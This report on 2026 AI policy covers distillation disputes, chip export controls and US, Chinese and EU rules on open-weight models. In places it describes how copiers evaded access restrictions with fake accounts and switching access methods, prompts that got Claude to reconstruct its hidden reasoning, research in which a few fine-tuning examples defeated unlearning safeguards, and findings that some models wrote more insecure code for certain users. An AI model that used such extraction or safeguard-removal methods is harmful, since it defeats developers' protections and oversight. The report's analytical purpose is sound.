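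OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The journal says it is "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The claim may be true, but it relies on accusations that outsiders have not been able to check. Copied answers may also reduce how much computation a developer needs for training, but they don't lower the cost of each computation. Because OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning traces, DeepSeek could not simply have collected them to train R1.

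### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this, which switched between access methods to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. An April State Department cable about Chinese copying had also named Moonshot, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

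TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that Moonshot denied the accusation. China's commerce ministry also rejected it and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

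Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that Moonshot AI's K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it can't establish how the text got there. People post conversations with Claude on the web, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that answers from OpenAI's models entered its training data that way.

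The dates also make it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. Because of the government's order in June, Fable was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and Moonshot must have finished much of K3's training by then. Moonshot might still have used Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which took the K2-Horizon team 8.6 days. Copying from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February, would fit the dates better. The government has not published evidence for its claim about Fable, though it may have some.

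### What the law protects

A closed developer's clearest claim is for breach of contract. The leading providers' terms generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, and a provider can close violators' accounts or sue them. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's charge as a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. A contract binds only those who agree to it, and downloading K3 doesn't require any agreement with Anthropic. An American court judgment may also be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

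Copyright is a weaker basis. American law protects only works with a human author, so an answer that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. Copyright also covers the wording of a text, not the method it describes, and a student model mainly needs the method. Closed developers would find it awkward to argue for broader protection, because they trained their own models on other people's writing.

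A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights can easily qualify, but someone who distils a model never obtains its weights, and a company can hardly claim that the answers it sells to the public are secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. It does not allow acquiring a secret through misrepresentation, so the use of fake accounts could strengthen a trade-secret claim. Officials who speak of "theft" go further than the public evidence supports. The conduct that Anthropic describes looks more like breach of contract and fraud.

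### Why laboratories hide reasoning traces

A developer has a better claim to trade secret protection for hidden reasoning traces than for answers, because it withholds the traces. The traces are also more useful to a competitor, since they contain the steps that a student model has to learn.

Hiding reasoning traces has led other developers to try to recover them. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such requests and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

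Keeping reasoning traces secret may protect a developer less than it hopes. A reconstructed trace may differ from the original but could still be good enough for training, since s1 learned well from examples full of errors. A competitor can also generate complete traces with R1 or Kimi K3 without deceiving anyone. Secrecy therefore mostly protects a closed developer's lead over the best open model. It also prevents customers from checking the full reasoning, and outside researchers from repeating on the developer's models the experiments they have done with R1's traces.

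### Should anyone police distillation?

In the July 2026 open letter, Microsoft and the other signatories defend distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Willison calls this the letter's "one surprising note". The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against them, without broad restrictions on distillation.

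Anthropic agrees with that part of the letter, and its February post calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The disagreement is about what counts as unlawful, which the letter does not define. Most companies could probably accept a rule against using false identities and evading regional bans. But if every breach of a provider's terms were unlawful, a provider could prohibit its customers from competing with it by adding a clause to those terms.

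Anthropic's main argument for policing copying is that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign armies and security services may obtain them. The risk is real, but a developer can add its own safeguards, as Z.ai did to some extent with GLM-5.2.

People worried about concentration also have a reason to support some protection against copying, because it may help to keep strong models on sale. If any customer can cheaply copy a model, its developer earns less from selling access and has more reason to keep its best model in-house or sell it only to a few trusted organisations.

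Policing distillation is likely to hurt newcomers most. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited those routes to set up false accounts. Future competitors and independent researchers use the same routes. An established laboratory can distil its own large models, but a start-up without one has to distil somebody else's.

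Cooperation between the leading laboratories could add to this advantage. Two months after Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, it began exchanging information with OpenAI and Google about unauthorised copying. This should help them recognise a network that moves from one provider to another, but it also gives three competitors a channel they could use to agree on whom to exclude.

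A strict rule against distillation would constrain an American start-up, which has assets and a reputation to lose, more than a foreign laboratory that can open new accounts through a reseller. Start-ups can avoid the problem by distilling from an open-weight model, if its licence allows that. They then depend on open developers continuing to publish, and some of those developers may have trained their models on the outputs of closed ones. There is little evidence on how many newcomers strict enforcement would stop, but a rule against fraud would put fewer of them at risk than a rule against distillation itself.

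### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to keep Chinese developers from matching or overtaking American developers. Distillation partly gets around the restrictions because the teacher model runs on an American company's chips. A Chinese developer that buys a million answers from Claude is in effect renting chips that it may not be allowed to buy.

Anthropic says distillation on a large scale itself requires advanced chips, which makes the controls doubly useful. The copying takes few of them, however. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 18 billion tokens of copied answers would take

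6 × 37 billion × 18 billion = 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 2,200 GPU-hours at half an H100's peak speed. DeepSeek-V3's own training took 2.79 million. Controls can hardly prevent the smaller job. They can make it harder to build a strong base model, or to run reinforcement learning at the scale that frontier developers now use.

More efficient training weakens the controls in another way. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

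log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years

even if it gets no more chips. Controls can therefore delay a dangerous ability but not keep it out of reach for good. They are better at preserving a lead, because the leader can use the same efficient methods on ten times as many chips.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have recently trailed the frontier by two to eight months, a much shorter lag than in this example. Distillation could be one reason. Chinese developers may also have better methods, have more chips than the example assumes, or be more willing to concentrate their computing power on one model.

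The best-known Chinese models don't show which explanation is right. DeepSeek trained V3 very efficiently, but it used H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so V3 is not evidence that a laboratory can do without American chips. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. K3 mainly reveals a gap in enforcement if he is right, but it shows how much a developer can achieve under the controls if he is wrong about both the chips and the copying.

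Anthropic argues that people mistake the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories for proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. The warning is fair, but without a measure of how much the copying helped, the same progress can't prove that the controls do work. The months since February offer a weak test of how much copying matters. Anthropic announced stronger defences that month, yet the best open model was still only three months behind on Raschka's index in December. If copying were the Chinese laboratories' main source of progress and the defences had stopped most of it, the lag should have grown, but the defences may have stopped very little.

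The evidence is clearer that chips limit how many people a Chinese developer can serve. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot AI had to stop registering new users because it had run out of computing power. Strong demand can also exhaust an American company's chips, but that company can buy more of the best ones. Publishing the weights relieved the shortage for customers abroad, since hosts outside China can run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot still needs its own chips to train K3's successor.

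## What have governments done about open weights, and what else is proposed?

As of early December 2026, developers in the United States, China and the European Union can still publish the weights of powerful models, but all three governments have begun to influence which models are released and who uses them. The Trump administration promotes American open models, leaves open models out of its safety tests, and restricts the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. China has proposed export licences for the weights of its largest models. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are among the most advanced.

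### America's tests leave out open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards in business and research. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly, and recommended giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government tests of the most advanced models before their release. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline and discussed it with the leading companies on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it. The government gets 30 days to review a model, during which the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

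Press accounts differ on which open models are exempt from these tests. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes an exemption for American companies' open models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would be exempt. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, mentions no difference between countries.

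Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most specific account of the framework's wording. Several people briefed on the framework said that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition exempts every open model, wherever it comes from, and the other accounts each describe part of the same exemption. The text remains secret, so this reading depends on what those people said.

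The exemption for open-weight models changes little for Chinese developers, who had no reason to volunteer for American tests. But it gives American developers an odd incentive to release strong models in a form they can't later withdraw, because they can avoid a 30-day review by publishing a model's weights instead of selling it as a service. The review is voluntary, but industry executives told *The Wall Street Journal* that skipping it would be risky.

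### Restrictions on Chinese models

American officials have considered much harsher treatment of Chinese open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration discussed an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the department had not done so by mid-October. The seven companies it added on 23 November were from South-East Asia, among them Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

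In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry protested against a ban on Chinese companies' AI in general, but the order was probably narrower, since two House committee chairmen recommended in November extending it beyond DeepSeek. The United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies that month, but AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) shows that these concerned trade secrets taken from Google, not open weights.

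The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report, with 12 recommendations, on 20 November after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main restrictions: the government should ban Chinese models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them.

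Their evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models is strong. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the programming tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. It also has a commercial reason to drop them, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

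The evidence of danger is weaker. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because the warning that ordinary tests may miss a problem applies to any AI system. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites more specific findings. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese programming models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government.

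These findings justify caution in government systems, but they do not prove sabotage. Training a model to avoid political topics might by itself make it write worse code when those topics come up, and the Manhattan Institute accepts that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Companies can also partly protect themselves. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

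A federal ban would not stop criminals from downloading Chinese models, and it would send government contractors back to a few closed American suppliers. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models partly to avoid relying on a few proprietary providers. Their November report therefore also recommends a national initiative to build American open-weight models.

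The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in September, is milder. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That might change what cautious companies choose, but the warnings would not make American models cheaper or better.

### Limits on rented chips

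The American measure most likely to reduce the supply of open weights limits Chinese developers' ability to get around chip export controls by renting chips in other countries. The Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for certain overseas data centres to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

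Moonshot trains its models largely on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all those providers, it would expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of these people thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it into 2027. One source also blamed American companies' defences against distillation for part of that delay. These accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company has confirmed them.

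Longer gaps between releases would increase the average capability lag. Suppose a developer's new model is *L* months behind the closed frontier when it comes out, and the developer publishes a new one every *T* months. The lag then grows from *L* to *L* + *T* before the next release, so its average is

*L* + *T*/2

If *L* is two months, doubling the interval from six months to twelve raises the average lag from five months to eight. The effect would be smaller in practice, because other developers publish in between. DeepSeek and Z.ai are also working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

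A longer lag would give defenders more time to prepare for each new ability that reaches the public. It would also let closed developers charge high prices for longer. The rule would reduce misuse risk but increase concentration, unless American or European developers filled the gap.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will choose the committee chairs from January, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their posts, and Democrats will decide what happens to the two men's recommendations.

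Chip limits have the best prospects because both parties support them. The Republican speaker of the House and his likely Democratic successor, Hakeem Jeffries, have each backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposed addition, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

Mandatory testing faces more obstacles. Five Democratic senators asked Trump in August to work with Congress on a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American models. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reports of safety incidents and to override only weaker state laws. But 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60, and Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. The administration could therefore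 probably block a law requiring tests of open models, which it excluded even from its voluntary tests.

### China's draft export controls

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking this as unconditional support. Xi's next point was about security and control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might make Beijing stop open releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents will, because Beijing already monitors the platforms where dissidents could reach a large audience.

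The Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or unpublished training methods if the model meets any one of these conditions:

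- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of, for example, performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No published Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could try to stay below the parameter limit. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The ranking condition is harder to avoid or predict, since the draft names no ranking body and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough.

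The controls may still have little direct effect on open releases. They do not cover technology that is already public, so nobody would need a licence to share K3. For new open-source projects, the ministry promises automatic licences that let companies export as soon as they register, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the ministry would learn about each major release in advance and could later refuse to approve one.

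The controls would still not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even for the largest models. A Chinese developer would therefore face fewer formalities if it kept its weights private and sold access from China. The American framework, by contrast, exempts open models and reviews closed ones.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the ministry works on the final list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, cites a report from an account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for both open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, so the interim system evidently allows the release of strong models. *How China's proposed AI export controls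 could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry also wants to protect Chinese intellectual property. These aims could lead to different decisions. To prevent attacks, the ministry would test each model for dangerous abilities, but to protect intellectual property from competitors, it would restrict the best models even if they were harmless.

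### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act partially exempts open models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, and publishes information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

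Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if its licence limits use to research, restricts users above a certain size or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence limits commercial use.

The exemption from documentation also ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a set threshold. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including evaluation. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. For an open model, evaluation before release is therefore much more important than any power the Commission has afterwards.

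This arrangement helps universities and small companies, whose models are unlikely to be the most dangerous. It gives little help to a developer that publishes a real competitor to the leading closed models, because that developer must meet all the duties.

### Comparing the proposals

Most proposals for new policies would reduce either the risk of misuse or the concentration of power, and some would make the other problem worse. Their likely effects are:

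| Proposal | Misuse risk | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Lower, if tests identify dangerous models before publication | Higher while only approved users have access |
| Delayed release of older models | Little change after a long delay, higher after a short one | Little change after a long delay, lower after a short one |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Higher if the releases are near the frontier, though tests would limit this | Lower for customers, but possibly higher among the leading laboratories |
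| Public compute | Slightly higher, unless funding depends on safety tests | Lower, because more organisations could train strong models |
| Competition enforcement | Little direct effect | Lower, but probably after years of litigation |

### Tiered release

Under tiered release, a developer tests a model first and then decides how widely to share it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a detailed version in November. The document is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. It divides models into three zones:

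- Green: the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or limits it to approved users, such as researchers and auditors.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

To choose a zone, the developer has to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do through further training, and consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues want the developer to judge these factors together, without a separate threshold for each. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be unacceptable in an open one, because the developer of a closed model can still monitor its users.

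The amount of testing would depend on how the model compares with those already available. A model more capable than any closed one would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation. This would spare most small teams the considerable cost of simulating a serious attack, a test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August. Security partners evaluated the model first, then more users got access through a paid service, and Z.ai published the weights later. The delay gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, but it could not make the published model safer. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards are fragile, citing research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. If a yellow-zone model is dangerous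 without its safeguards, a staged release only delays that danger.

The strongest objection is that the developer judges its own model. Z.ai helped write the framework and decides which zone its models belong in, while its investors and customers want new releases. A lax competitor could also weaken a careful developer's limits, because once somebody has published an equally capable model, another release adds much less risk and a yellow-zone model may move to green. An independent body with the power to block releases would solve part of this problem, but it would also decide who may compete with the leading laboratories.

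The framework also leaves out the danger that a model escapes human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. This omission is questionable because they also point out that a developer cannot make users install a fix, and that problem applies equally to a model that pursues harmful goals and one with an ordinary flaw.

### Publishing older models

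A closed developer could publish a model's weights after a fixed delay, once it had earned most of its money from the model. xAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. The Manhattan Institute says the leading laboratories generally keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

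The effects of delayed release depend mostly on the length of the delay. Suppose closed developers published each model's weights after 12 months, while other open models were only four months behind the frontier. Anyone could then have downloaded an equally capable model eight months earlier, so the release would add little danger but also do little to lower prices. If closed developers published after two months instead, they would halve the lag between open and closed models, but defenders would have only two months to prepare for each new capability.

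Releasing weights would help researchers even after a long delay. They could run o1, for example, and read the raw reasoning traces that OpenAI hid from its customers. They could also compare several generations of a closed model without asking its developer for access.

The main objection to a fixed delay is that its length doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might still be dangerous a year later. A schedule would therefore need an exception for models that fail a safety test, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

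### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

Leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

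The schedule is meant to help businesses that build on American open models. Companies publish these models irregularly, so a business cannot be sure that a better version will follow. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Chinese models also have more generous licences. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases had one of two common permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases. Regular American releases would let many hosts compete to offer the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing.

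A suitable model has to be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that it gives away its developer's main advantage. The Manhattan Institute accepts that this range is narrow. With Chinese models about four months behind, an American laboratory would have to publish a model close to its current best. If the chip rule slowed Chinese releases, the range would widen and the trade would be easier to carry out.

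The proposal's greatest weakness is that the laboratories may not need the extra legal protection it offers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have exchanged information about unauthorised copying since April without agreeing to publish anything. A laboratory that valued its secrets more than the protection could decline. If all three accepted, they could cooperate more freely with one another, while their competitors would receive only the models the three chose to share. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the protection to specific security information and excluding discussion of prices, customers or release dates.

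### Public compute

Governments could also pay for the chips that new developers need. Garbarino and Moolenaar have proposed an American initiative that would combine public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That access could matter as much as the chips, because closed developers' terms generally forbid such training, known as distillation. American start-ups would be able to do it legally, though the closed developers would probably demand payment or resist.

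A moderately large programme could train a strong model. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100 chips would cost about $350 million a year. In 90 days they would provide

20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million GPU-hours

or about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training took. A group of universities could use them to train a good base model, repeat failed runs and publish everything it learned. The government could require safety tests as a condition of access, which is easier than imposing them on a private company that needs no public money.

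The same 20,000 chips would amount to only about 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, which is the most serious objection to public compute as a remedy for concentration. Public compute could support several developers behind the leaders and maintain the supply of open models if companies stopped publishing them, but it is unlikely to produce a leader without far more spending. Governments would also have to keep paying for newer models. If the programme rented its chips, much of the money would go to the cloud companies that already own most AI chips.

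### Competition enforcement

Competition authorities could block takeovers, forbid exclusive chip contracts, or make a cloud company sell its shares in a laboratory that competes with its own. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers. The companies' investments in these laboratories have grown a great deal since then.

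Enforcement would not involve publishing weights, so it would add little to the risk of misuse. It also addresses the ownership of chips, which open weights do not change. Separating chip owners from laboratories could give newcomers fairer access to computing power, although it would not increase the supply of chips.

The usual objection to competition cases is that they are too slow. The American government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. In AI, the lead has recently changed hands about every seven weeks. Breaking up a laboratory could also be counterproductive, since each part would have to pay for its own research and training. Authorities could act faster by reviewing new takeovers and exclusive contracts before they take effect, but this would leave existing stakes in place.
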